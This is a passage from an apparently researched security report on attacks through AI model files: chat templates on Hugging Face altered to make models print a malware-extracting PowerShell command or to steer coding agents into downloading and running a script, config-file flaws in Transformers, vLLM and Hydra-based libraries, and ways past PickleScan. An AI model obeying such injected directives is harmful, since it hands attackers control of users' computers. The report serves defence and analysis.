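On November 26 Mir2k replaced both templates. The new version added a French system message that told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the command-line program built into Windows. If the user copied the command into PowerShell and ran it, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it. Mir2k updated the templates again about nine hours later. The first command looked for the model in a particular folder, and the second searched more widely.

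The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, is a remote access trojan, meaning it gives someone else control of the computer. It can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and it targets two cryptocurrency wallets. It also steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, although according to KIberblick it can't read entries protected by Chrome's newer encryption. When the computer is idle, the trojan mines cryptocurrency. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, and trying to end its process crashes Windows. Most of its size comes from a bundled copy of Tor, software that hides where network traffic goes.

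Mir2k's finished attack was easy to notice because it added its instruction to every conversation, whereas Fogel and colleagues' templates did nothing until a particular phrase appeared. Anyone who tried the updated model would probably have seen an unexplained command at the top of the first answer. Some would have found this odd and stopped, but others may have taken it for a setup step, especially if they were used to copying commands from a chatbot.

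### Why a scan at upload could not see the attack

A reviewer who examined one of the Mir2k files on November 25 would have found a clean template and a model that behaved normally. The table shows what some simple checks could have revealed before and after the update.

| Check | November 25 | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Read the template inside the file | Nothing unusual | An instruction to print a command |
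| Ask the model a few questions | Normal answers | Answers that begin with a command, if the model obeys |
| Compare the file's size with its tensor table | Unexplained data at the end | Unexplained data at the end |
| Compare the file's hash with that of the first upload | No change | A different file |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The template is part of the GGUF file, so Mir2k could not change the template without changing the file's hash. A company that had recorded the hash and kept using the same file would have avoided the harmful template. It would still have had the trojan on its disk, because a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed. Hodgkinson had advised comparing templates over time, which would also have revealed the update.

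Only the size comparison would have raised suspicion from the first day, because a model file does not need 11 megabytes of unexplained data. The comparison would not have shown what the extra data was or how Mir2k planned to use it.

The template update was a new commit, so it should have started another antivirus scan on the hub. Hugging Face and Cisco have both said the scan covers every file, but KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that it covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with nine billion weights takes up 2.25 gigabytes even at 2 bits per weight, and most people use 4 bits or more. The scan therefore almost certainly skipped the larger Mir2k model, both at upload and after the update.

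According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Mir2k had compressed the program in one file, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognizes. In the other, it had added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would have read only filler.

A scanner that looks for dangerous templates might also have missed the new ones. *PAIT GGUF 101*, Palo Alto Networks' description of a detection rule for GGUF files, covers templates that could run code because an engine processes them without a sandbox. Mir2k's template ran no code itself, but added a sentence that a person had to act on.

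Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program at the end of a model file with a template switched on days later. Each half looks less serious alone, because the hidden program cannot start by itself and the printed command would have nothing to extract without it.

### Why safetensors refuses appended data

Mir2k could not have hidden the program in the same place in a safetensors file. The loader for that format checks that the tensors listed in the header fill the rest of the file exactly. If 11 megabytes remain after the last tensor, the loader reports an error and doesn't open the file.

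GGUF engines could make a similar check, because the tensor table already has the numbers they need. They would have to allow for a little padding at the end, but that is far smaller than a Windows program.

The check would block only this hiding place. Düzgün points out that a safetensors model still comes with a chat template, where an attacker can put the same instruction. The command could then download a program instead of extracting one. An attacker can also store a program inside the weights by altering the least significant bits of many numbers, which hardly affects the model. Researchers demonstrated this in a 2021 project called EvilModel. The tensors would still have the right sizes, so the safetensors loader would accept the file.

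### timdedid: instructions for coding agents

The three timdedid models were identical copies of one file, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and had no program hidden in them. Their three names were aimed at people who work in computer security. One name began with "qwen3.8," which suggested a newer model than the file contained.

Their template checked for "What is" in the user's latest message. If it was there, the template inserted a fake system directive into the model's input. The directive told any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. ThreatRoundup reports that the script was on a hacked WordPress site. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

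In an ordinary chat program, this attack works only if the user runs the command that the model writes. A coding agent, however, passes the model's commands to the operating system, and some users let it do so without approving each one. With those settings, a question such as "What is this function for?" could lead the agent to download and run the attacker's script. If the agent asks for approval first, the user has a chance to notice that the command has nothing to do with the question.

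It is unclear how often the attack would have worked. The model had to both follow the directive and produce a valid tool call, and a model this small may often fail at either. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, usually failed to carry out the attacker's goal in Fogel and colleagues' agent tests, although those tests used a different hidden instruction.

The trigger, "What is", made the attack easier to discover. The phrase appears in so many questions that a short test would probably have activated it, and a reviewer who printed the finished prompt would have seen the directive. A tester who looked only at scores might still have missed it, because a benchmark without tools gives the model nothing to run and could count a strange reply as an ordinary wrong answer.

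### Dates, removal and the platforms' response

Reports of the attack disagree about when it began. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of an article on the Japanese news site Gigazine, says that Mir2k published the first model on November 14 and the second on November 16. KIberblick and Faisal both give November 22 and 24. The later dates are more likely right, because ThreatRoundup's detailed summary of Düzgün's findings also says the account created its repositories on November 22. It created 14 that day, which may be the source of the November 14 date. All the reports agree that the templates changed on November 26, so by the later dates the trojan was on the site for two to four days before the models began to print the command.

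The timdedid models went up on November 21 and 22, according to Faisal.

The five models had 2,428 downloads on November 27, when Düzgün's report described them all as still online. Faisal's headline gives that figure as the total before Hugging Face took them down, but by the time Faisal wrote on November 28, the count had reached 2,807 and Hugging Face had disabled the models for breaching its content policy. Some of the last 379 downloads may have come from researchers who had read the report. KIberblick confirmed through Hugging Face's API on November 29 that all five were disabled.

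Disabling a repository doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded or copies on other sites. On November 29, a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick checked the copy without downloading the model. It requested the manifest, a short list of the model's files and their hashes, and found a hash that matched the malicious file in Düzgün's report. Ollama could have found the copy the same way. This method finds only exact copies, because changing a single character of the template produces a different hash.

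Ollama does not appear to have responded publicly by early December, and neither it nor Hugging Face seems to have announced a check for hidden instructions in chat templates. Hugging Face's description of its malware scan doesn't mention templates. Pillar Security (2025) had called the platforms' earlier decision to leave vetting to users "a significant accountability gap." Hugging Face acted quickly against the five repositories once a researcher had identified them, but unless it has added a check without announcing it, the next altered template will also stay online until someone outside the company finds it.

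## Configuration files that cause code to run: Transformers and Hydra

The five malicious GGUF models did nothing until a person or an agent ran a command. Between August 2025 and March 2026, an attacker could remove the need for that command by adding one line to a model's config.json. On some installations of Transformers, loading the model then ran the attacker's program, even if the user had left trust_remote_code off.

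Companies had good reason to rely on that setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Hugging Face alone had around 2.1 million models, so a company can refuse custom code and still use most of the available models. The setting guards against a simple attack in which someone copies a harmless model, hides a program in its Python files and publishes the copy as an improvement.

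### How a line of text started a program

Researchers found the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, by following the fields of config.json through the library's code. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces it to a feature for speeding up attention, the calculation by which a model relates each token to the others. Several programs can do this calculation, including fast ones compiled for particular chips, called kernels. Since March 2025, Transformers had been able to download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages.

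An attack would have worked like this:

1. The user loaded a model by name, and Transformers downloaded its config.json.
2. The library set the fields it knew, such as the vocabulary size. It then copied every other field in the file onto an internal configuration object, whatever the field's name.
3. One of those names belonged to an internal field that recorded which attention program to use. Ordinarily, only the library's own code would set it.
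4. While building the model, the library read this field. A value such as "eager" selected a built-in program. But if the value was two names separated by a slash, which is how Hugging Face identifies an account and its repository, the library treated it as the location of a kernel.
5. The library downloaded the Python package from that repository and imported it. Importing a package runs its startup file, so the attacker's code ran with the user's rights.
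6. Loading finished, and the user had a working model.

Hugging Face's developers had guarded against part of this. When Transformers read a configuration file, it replaced the value of the public field for choosing the attention program with the user's own choice. It also removed the internal field when saving a configuration, but not when reading one, so an attacker could still exploit that field by setting it in a file the library would read.

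The trust_remote_code setting made no difference because the kernel loader never checked it. The setting controlled the Python files that come with new model designs, and kernels were downloaded separately.

The attacker's program was in a different repository from the model, so a scan of the model package would have covered only the weights, the tokenizer and a config.json with one unfamiliar line. Naming a specific revision of the model, as Hugging Face advises, would have kept config.json from changing, but the attacker could still have changed the program in the other repository later.

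Pluto demonstrated the attack with a package that read files containing cloud credentials and login keys and then contacted an outside server. The user saw no warning, and the model loaded normally.

### Who was exposed

The attack worked only if a computer had a version of Transformers from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and the optional kernels package, and someone loaded a malicious model on it. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and doesn't mention the kernels requirement. Pluto's narrower range is more convincing, because Pluto identifies the change in 4.56.0 that introduced the vulnerability. A company deciding whether to upgrade can safely rely on the wider range, but it would mislead one trying to work out whether it had been at risk.

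The exposure lasted 187 days, from the release of version 4.56.0 on August 29, 2025, to the release of the fixed version, 5.3.0, on March 4, 2026. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period, roughly 35% of all Transformers downloads.

That number greatly overstates how many people or computers were exposed. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads over the same period, or one for every 136 downloads of a vulnerable Transformers version. Repeated automated downloads also inflate the count, as with the malicious GGUF models.

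The 1.7 million figure is a rough limit, because one download can serve many computers, and some downloads went to computers with other versions of Transformers. But it is a much better guide to the scale than 232 million.

Pluto argues that the need for the kernels package "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, since the package is most common on servers with graphics processors, which often hold valuable credentials. It is reasonable to say that the requirement concentrated the risk, but Pluto's own figures show that it also reduced it. Pluto also describes the package as the default for every setup that uses graphics processors, which is hard to reconcile with so few downloads. But downloads were growing quickly, from about 30,000 a week to 270,000, so many more machines would have been vulnerable if the flaw had been discovered later.

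Pluto did not report any attack that used the flaw. An automated forecast from September 2026, shown in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), put the chance of exploitation in the following month at about 0.5%. Such forecasts rely partly on records of past attacks, which may not include attacks that leave the model working normally.

### Why the severity was both 9.6 and 7.8

Pluto rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. Hugging Face lowered the score to 7.8, the figure in the public records. The two sides agreed on what the flaw allowed an attacker to do but differed over how to describe it in CVSS, a scoring system in which an analyst answers eight questions about a vulnerability and a formula turns the answers into a number.

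The 7.8 score in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) is based on a "local" attack rather than a "network" one, even though the file comes from the internet. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* defines "local" to include tricking someone into opening a malicious document. On this reading, config.json is the document, and the attack happens when the user opens it.

Another question is whether the damage extends beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. The table shows how the score changes with these two answers when the other six stay the same.

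| Type of attack | Does the damage extend further? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Local | No | 7.8 |
| Network | No | 8.8 |
| Network | Yes | 9.6 |

For the upper two rows, CVSS adds an impact score of 5.873 to a score for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The second score is 1.835 for a local attack and 2.835 for a network attack, because the formula multiplies by 0.55 for "local" and 0.85 for "network." CVSS rounds the totals, 7.708 and 8.708, up to the next tenth, which gives 7.8 and 8.8. If the damage from a network attack extends beyond the vulnerable component, the formula adjusts the impact score and raises the total by 8%, which gives 9.6.

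The organization behind CVSS has been inconsistent about whether attacks through downloaded files are local or network attacks. The security company Tripwire found that the organization's user guide classed them as local, while its published examples classed a malicious PDF as a network attack. Analysts have split over other model files in the same way. For a flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo library, OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) gives a score of 9.8, while *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) from CERT.hr, Croatia's national cybersecurity team, gives 7.8. The higher score is for a flaw that requires no user action, although this one takes effect only when someone loads a file.

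The choice of score matters because CVSS calls scores of 9.0 and above "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high." A company that fixes critical flaws within days and high ones within a month would have set different deadlines for the same Transformers flaw depending on whose score it used. The score is a poor basis for that decision when the software is meant to open strangers' files. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone in the company loads models from unfamiliar accounts and has the kernels package installed.

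### A fix in March and an advisory in May

Pluto reported the flaw on February 23, 2026, through huntr, a site for reporting security problems in AI software. An automated system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from two years earlier, so Pluto contacted Hugging Face through GitHub. A Hugging Face developer proposed a fix on March 2, and the company released it two days later. By Pluto's count, the process took ten days.

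After the fix, Transformers no longer copies two specific internal fields from a configuration file, and it loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code.

The change to the kernel loader gives stronger protection than refusing two named fields. That refusal is a blocklist, which works only if the developers have thought of every dangerous field. Pluto would have preferred an allowlist of fields that a file may set. The loader's check applies at the step that runs code, so even if an attacker finds another way to name a kernel, the loader will stop unless the user has given permission.

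Hugging Face fixed the problem quickly but did little to tell users about it. The public record, CVE-2026-4372, did not appear until May 24, 81 days after the release, although huntr had reserved the number on March 18. Before May 24, users had only the release notes. In the copy kept as overctrl's *release notes* (2026), the phrase "a security vulnerability" appears in a sentence about several kernel repairs, far below the descriptions of new models. The notes did not mention the severity or that an attacker could run code.

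The delay in publishing details probably helped attackers more than users. Such a delay can give users time to upgrade before attackers learn what to look for, but the change to the source code had been public since March 2 under the title "Fix kernels security issue," and anyone who read it could have worked out the flaw. Meanwhile, companies that rely on vulnerability databases to identify urgent updates had no entry to find for nearly three months.

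Many users were slow to upgrade. Downloads of fixed versions did not overtake downloads of vulnerable ones until April 5. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total.

Pluto blames the quiet announcement, but the difficulty of upgrading was probably another reason. Many of the vulnerable downloads were of version 4.57, and the first fixed version was 5.3.0. Upgrading from version 4 to version 5 can break existing programs, so some teams would have waited even with a clear warning. Download figures from the months after the advisory could help tell the two explanations apart, but Pluto's figures end at about the time the advisory appeared.

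### When the file overrode the user's setting

Upgrading to Transformers 5.3.0 did not fix a related flaw, CVE-2026-5241, which affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, but GCVE and *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere*, from the security company Checkmarx, list every version before 5.5.0. A careful company would therefore use version 5.5.0 or later.

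LightGlue needs a second model to find the points it matches. Its config.json therefore contains a smaller configuration for that model, and Transformers loads the two configurations in turn. If a user loaded LightGlue with trust_remote_code set to false, but an attacker had written "trust_remote_code: true" in config.json, Transformers applied the user's setting to LightGlue itself and the file's setting when it loaded the second model's configuration. It then ran the attacker's Python files without prompting the user.

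The model's publisher could therefore give permission on behalf of the person loading it. According to SentinelOne, a security company, the fix removed the field from LightGlue's configuration and stopped the library from passing its value to the second model.

Vulners' *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) dates the original report to February 26, three days after Pluto's report, and the public record to June 3. According to GCVE, US government analysts knew of a demonstration but no attacks at that point. The severity scores differ again, with OSV giving 7.7 and Checkmarx 9.6.

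Developers of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, made similar mistakes. The table shows four ways in which code could run with trust_remote_code off.

| Vulnerability | Software | Why the setting failed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM before 0.11.1 | An entry in config.json pointed to Python code in a repository, and vLLM fetched and ran it without checking the setting |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | The code for two model designs always used "true" when it loaded certain components |
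| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with kernels | The kernel loader did not check the setting |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers before 5.5.0 | The value in LightGlue's config.json replaced the user's |

NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* describes a flaw in the code for one family of NVIDIA models. vLLM's developers fixed it and later fixed a broader version of the same problem. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-27893 survived both fixes because the mistakes were in separate files for individual model designs, which the earlier fixes did not change.

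The pattern suggests that more such flaws will appear. A user makes one choice, but every piece of code that might load something from a package has to receive that choice and apply it. Developers keep adding code for new model designs, and a single omission is enough to create another flaw. Pluto draws a parallel with PyTorch's weights_only setting, which also failed to stop code from running in 2025. It advises companies to treat loading a model as running a program, and to do it in an isolated environment whatever the settings.

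### Settings that name a function

In the Transformers cases, a configuration file reached code that its developers had not meant it to reach. Unit 42's January 2026 report concerns Hydra, a tool that is supposed to run what a configuration file names. Hydra is a Python library maintained by Meta that researchers use to describe complicated programs in settings files.

Suppose a researcher wants to try several optimizers, the programs that adjust a model's weights during training. The researcher puts one optimizer's name in a settings file under the key "_target_" and adds a learning rate of 0.01. Hydra's instantiate function finds the Python object with that name and calls it with the learning rate. To try another optimizer, the researcher changes one line of text instead of writing new code.

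Hydra will call any Python function that a settings file names and the program can import, not only optimizers and other model components. Python includes functions that run a string of text as a program or pass a command to the operating system. If a settings file names one of these and supplies code or a command as the argument, Hydra will run it.

This is harmless when researchers write their own settings files, because they could run the same code directly. It becomes dangerous when the settings come from a stranger's model. The three libraries in Unit 42's report passed downloaded settings to instantiate without checking them:

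- **NeMo**, NVIDIA's framework for building AI models, keeps a model in an archive that contains the weights and a settings file called model_config.yaml. It passed the contents of that file to Hydra before it started to build the model. The flaw appears to date from 2020 or earlier, and Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format in January 2026.
- **Uni2TS**, a Salesforce library for forecasting from data such as sales or temperature records, used Hydra to interpret one setting in config.json.
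- **FlexTok**, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, took settings either from config.json or from the metadata inside a safetensors file.

The libraries used Hydra only to create their own components, and Unit 42 thinks their developers overlooked that Hydra would also call any other function. Unit 42 told the developers about the problem in April 2025. FlexTok's developers changed their code in June, Salesforce released a fix on July 31, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2.

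The advisory for Uni2TS took even longer than the one for Transformers. *CVE-2026-22584* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a publication date of January 9, 2026, 162 days after the fix.

Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025. Models that depend on the three libraries had tens of millions of downloads in total but, as with Transformers, this doesn't show how many people loaded them with a vulnerable version of the library.

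The same mistake could exist elsewhere. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Many probably use it only for the developers' own settings, which would be safe. Datasets have configuration files too, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion into the company's systems began partly with template injection in a dataset configuration.

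### Why safetensors did not protect these users

Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors files, which many users would have taken as a sign that the models were safe to load. The weights could not run code, as the format's designers promised, but the configuration files that came with them could cause code to run.

With Uni2TS, those settings were in a separate file, so the format of the weights didn't matter. FlexTok is more surprising because the harmful settings could be inside the safetensors file itself. Safetensors metadata can hold only text, so FlexTok's developers wrote each list or group of settings as text in Python's notation.

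When FlexTok loaded the file, it converted this text back into lists and groups using a Python function that accepts only plain values, such as numbers and strings, and does not run code. But one of those values could be the name of a function, and another could be a program written as text. FlexTok then passed the result to Hydra, which called the named function. A scanner could have correctly confirmed that the file was valid safetensors and contained only text, and the user would still have run the attacker's code.

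NeMo's weights could be in PyTorch's older, pickle-based format. According to Unit 42, PyTorch's allowlist should have prevented a malicious pickle file from running arbitrary code. But the settings file in the same archive was not checked.

Unit 42 contrasted these libraries with Hugging Face's core ones, which it considered secure because they accept only simple values from config.json and pass them to a fixed set of components. Yet Transformers still contained CVE-2026-4372 when Unit 42 published its report in January 2026. A simple text value passed to one of the library's own components triggered the vulnerability. Restricting a file to simple values helps only if no later code treats one of them as the location or name of a program.

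### Blocking names and checking objects

Hydra's developers first responded with a blocklist of dangerous function names. Before calling a function named in the settings, Hydra checked the name against the list and refused the call if it found a match.

The weakness is that one Python function can have many names. When a programmer imports a function into a module, other code can reach it through that module as well as through its original location. A list of exact names covers only those its writers know about, and every additional library on the computer may add another. Unit 42 found the blocklist easy to get around for this reason.

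With an allowlist, any name left off the list is refused instead of accepted. But an allowlist that approves every name beginning with "nemo" can still accept a function that nobody considered. If one of NeMo's modules imports an operating-system function for its own use, that function also gets a name beginning with "nemo," although NVIDIA did not write it and never meant a model file to use it.

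NVIDIA's fix addresses this with two checks. NeMo first compares the name with an allowlist of approved packages, which includes its own and PyTorch's. It then imports the object and checks that it is a type of component NeMo expects or comes from a module on another allowlist. An operating-system function fails this second check under any name, because Python records the module it originally came from. NeMo also searches the settings for targets nested inside the first and checks each one.

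The order matters because importing a module can run code. NeMo checks the name before the import so that it doesn't load an arbitrary module just to find out whether it is acceptable. It then checks the imported object to catch functions that have an approved name but come from somewhere else.

Hydra is moving to a similar system. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (August 21, 2026) describes the danger in Hydra itself and lists version 1.3.4, which added the blocklist, as the fix. But Hydra's own documentation, *Execution whitelist*, warns that the blocklist in version 1.3 "must not be relied on as a security boundary." A company whose programs pass strangers' settings to Hydra should follow the documentation, even though it could reasonably conclude from NVD that it is safe if its software inventory shows version 1.3.4.

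Version 1.4 introduces an allowlist, and version 1.5 will require one unless the programmer turns the checks off. The project's documentation labels 1.4 a release candidate, a version published for final testing. The allowlist has to come from the program because an attacker who can edit the settings file could otherwise approve the malicious function there, which was the problem with LightGlue's configuration.

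According to its *Target authorization rules*, Hydra checks both the name and the object, much as NeMo does. If a programmer approves a whole package, Hydra confirms that the imported function belongs to it. If the programmer approves one exact name, Hydra accepts the function behind that name even if it comes from another package, unless it is one of the functions Hydra always refuses. Hydra also checks functions that an approved function returns, because an attacker could otherwise use a harmless function to obtain a dangerous one.

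Even a strict allowlist controls only which functions a file can call, not what Hydra lets those functions do with their arguments. Hydra's *Restricted targets* explains, for example, that if a programmer approves a function that starts other programs, the settings file can choose which program to start. A programmer might also approve a function that opens saved Python objects, forgetting that opening them can run code. The safest entries are functions that do one narrow job, such as creating a particular model layer, and can't do harm, whatever numbers or text the file supplies.

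### What a reviewer would have seen

The malicious settings in these cases were all readable text, but a reviewer who opened the files would have struggled to know what the software would do with them.

| Case | What the file would have shown | What the reviewer needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | An extra field in config.json that looked like a choice of attention program, with an account and repository name | Transformers would download and run code from that repository |
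| CVE-2026-5241 | "trust_remote_code: true" in LightGlue's config.json | The file's value would replace the user's |
| NeMo | A function name and its arguments in model_config.yaml, inside the model archive | Hydra would call functions that were not part of NeMo |
| Uni2TS | A function name and its arguments in config.json | The library would pass this one setting to Hydra |
| FlexTok | A function name and its arguments in config.json or in the safetensors metadata | The library would convert the text and pass it to Hydra |

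The LightGlue setting would have been the easiest to notice, since many companies already search for that phrase, but they usually search their own programs, and the malicious value was in the downloaded file. Someone reviewing a NeMo file might have noticed a long string of Python code where a number should be. The "_target_" key would not have looked suspicious, because normal NeMo files use it too.

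The Transformers field was probably the hardest to judge. Its name, "_attn_implementation_internal," sounds like a technical detail that a reviewer can ignore, and a new model could plausibly have a custom attention program. Pluto recommends searching old downloads for this field, which is easy now that its function is known.

Searching for suspicious words in general works badly. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 150,000 Hugging Face repositories and used simple rules to search their configuration files for file paths, web addresses and references to other repositories. The rules flagged 13,091 repositories for file paths, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories.

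Most of these were almost certainly harmless, since people routinely copy and adapt one another's models and often leave the original's name in the file. Ding and colleagues examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a tool that uses a language model to read each configuration alongside the libraries involved and the instructions for running the repository's model. The tool identified two as risky, and the researchers agreed, after their own inspection, that the other 998 were not.

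The tool sensibly considers the software as well as the file, but two positive cases are too few to show how reliably it would find others. Both were repositories whose configuration pointed to unknown repositories, and the researchers describe the danger as potential. They tested only repositories that the simple rules had already flagged, so the experiment could not show what those rules had missed.

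The rules would probably have missed CVE-2026-4372. The field's name does not contain "file" or "url," its value is neither a web address nor a path that starts with a slash, and the rule about repository names examined a different field. Ding and colleagues published their study in May 2025, three months before Transformers 4.56.0, when ignoring the line would have been correct. The same config.json that was harmless in version 4.55 could run an attacker's program after an upgrade to 4.56.

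## Pickle model files and the scanner that missed malicious ones

Unlike the configuration attacks, an attack through a pickle file doesn't rely on a mistake in the software that reads the file, because Python's pickle format is designed to call functions when someone opens a file. Hugging Face checks these files with PickleScan, an open-source scanner. In 2025 the security companies Sonatype and JFrog described seven ways to get malicious code past it.

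### How opening a file runs code

A trained model in a computer's memory is an object made of smaller objects, such as layers and tensors. Pickle saves the model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. To open the file, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, where each new item goes on top.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a library that saves each tensor as the name of a function and the name of a file. Python rebuilds the tensor like this:

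1. An import instruction finds the function by its name and puts it on the stack.
2. Another instruction adds the function's argument, in this case the name of the file that holds the weights.
3. A call instruction removes both from the stack, runs the function with that argument and puts the result, the finished tensor, in their place.
4. After the last object is complete, a stop instruction returns the model to the program that opened the file.

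The functions named in a pickle file don't have to be related to models. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python then runs that command with the user's rights while loading the file. The file's remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

Malicious code can also run after a model has loaded. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026. In 22 of them the code ran during loading, and in the other 19 only when a program used the loaded model. A reviewer who loaded one of those 19 on an isolated machine without using it would have seen no malicious behavior.

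Since version 1.6, PyTorch, the most common library for building models, has saved the pickle instructions and the tensors' numbers as separate files in a ZIP archive. A scanner therefore has to open the archive and find the instructions before it can check them.

### How common pickle files still are

Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle together had more than 400 million downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories.

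Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier survey included older models that people still download, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths. Qin and colleagues also confirmed that files really used pickle, instead of relying on file extensions, but this excluded only 580 of 10,125 suspected files. Many older models still use pickle. Most new ones avoid it, but there are prominent exceptions, including a file from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

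Pickle files also appear in packages whose weights are in a safer format. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the package, and people who fine-tune recent language models sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings.

### How PickleScan checks a file

PickleScan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares their names with a blocklist. It flags matches as dangerous and gives names it doesn't know a weaker "suspicious" warning.

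Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One scanner can therefore flag a malicious model that another misses, but a false alarm from any scanner marks a harmless model as unsafe.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) points out that this method works only if PickleScan interprets a file exactly as PyTorch does. Several of the seven vulnerabilities arose because the two interpreted files differently.

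| Vulnerability | What PickleScan did | What happened on loading | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1889 | Relied on file extensions and overlooked a pickle file inside the archive | PyTorch opened the file | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | Relied on the extension and read the file as the wrong type | PyTorch recognized the type from the contents | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-1944 | Stopped at an inconsistency in the archive's file names | PyTorch accepted the archive | 0.0.23 |
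| CVE-2025-1945 | Missed the pickle file because of altered archive headers | PyTorch accepted the archive | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Stopped at a checksum error | PyTorch ignored the error | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-1716 | Gave no warning about a call to Python's package installer | Python made the call | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | Gave only the weaker warning about a function inside a blocked module | Python called the function | 0.0.31 |

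Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes the four PickleScan flaws that version 0.0.23 fixed. JFrog reported three others on June 29, 2025, and the maintainer fixed them on September 2, three months before JFrog published the details.

Anyone can change a file's extension, so it is poor evidence of what the file contains. PyTorch checks the contents instead, but in CVE-2025-10155, PickleScan relied on the extension. It chose the wrong method for reading the file, got an error and never examined the malicious instructions.

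**Archive errors.** A ZIP archive stores a checksum for each file inside it so software can detect damage. PickleScan stopped scanning when a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch still loaded the file. PyTorch has a legitimate reason to accept such files, because it lets users save models without checksums. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), other software may fail to unzip models saved this way, but PyTorch will still load them.

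JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason. This makes sense for a company, which can usually choose another model, but a hub that did the same would remove many harmless files. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid Hugging Face scan result, about 7% of the pickle files in their survey. They inspected every one and found nothing malicious.

CVE-2025-10157 resembles the weakness in Hydra's first blocklist because PickleScan also compared exact names. PickleScan still gave a weak warning, but such warnings are so common that users have little reason to act on them. Hugging Face had labeled about a third of the scanned files in Qin and colleagues' survey "caution."

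In five of the seven cases, PickleScan and PyTorch interpreted the same file differently. In the other two, CVE-2025-1716 and CVE-2025-10157, PickleScan could read the instructions but didn't treat the function as dangerous. The maintainer can fix each difference after someone reports it, but more will appear as long as the scanner and the loader use separate code to open files. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which five AI frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

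JFrog found three vulnerabilities in PickleScan and rated the severity of each 9.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) rates another vulnerability 6.5, although it too lets a malicious file past the scanner. The lower score is based on the assumption that no confidential data is lost. A scanner crash doesn't expose such data, but the malicious model can when a computer later loads it. A company that uses PickleScan should treat all these vulnerabilities as equally urgent.

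### PyTorch's safer setting and the flaw that broke it

PyTorch can also restrict what a pickle file may do while it loads. When the weights_only setting is on, the loader accepts only functions and object types on an allowlist, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors. The loader checks each name when it reaches the instruction that refers to it, so the check doesn't depend on a separate scanner that could interpret the file differently. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6.

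In PyTorch versions before 2.6, an attacker could run code even with weights_only on. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with finding the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which has a severity of 9.3. According to a comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), PyTorch still supported an old format based on tar archives, which it could load only without restrictions, so it loaded these files that way whatever the user had chosen. Version 2.6 refuses them if weights_only is on.

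The flaw mattered most to careful users, because before PyTorch 2.6 they had to turn the setting on themselves. vLLM's developers had turned it on to fix an earlier vulnerability that let a malicious model run code. According to Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, their fix didn't work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.

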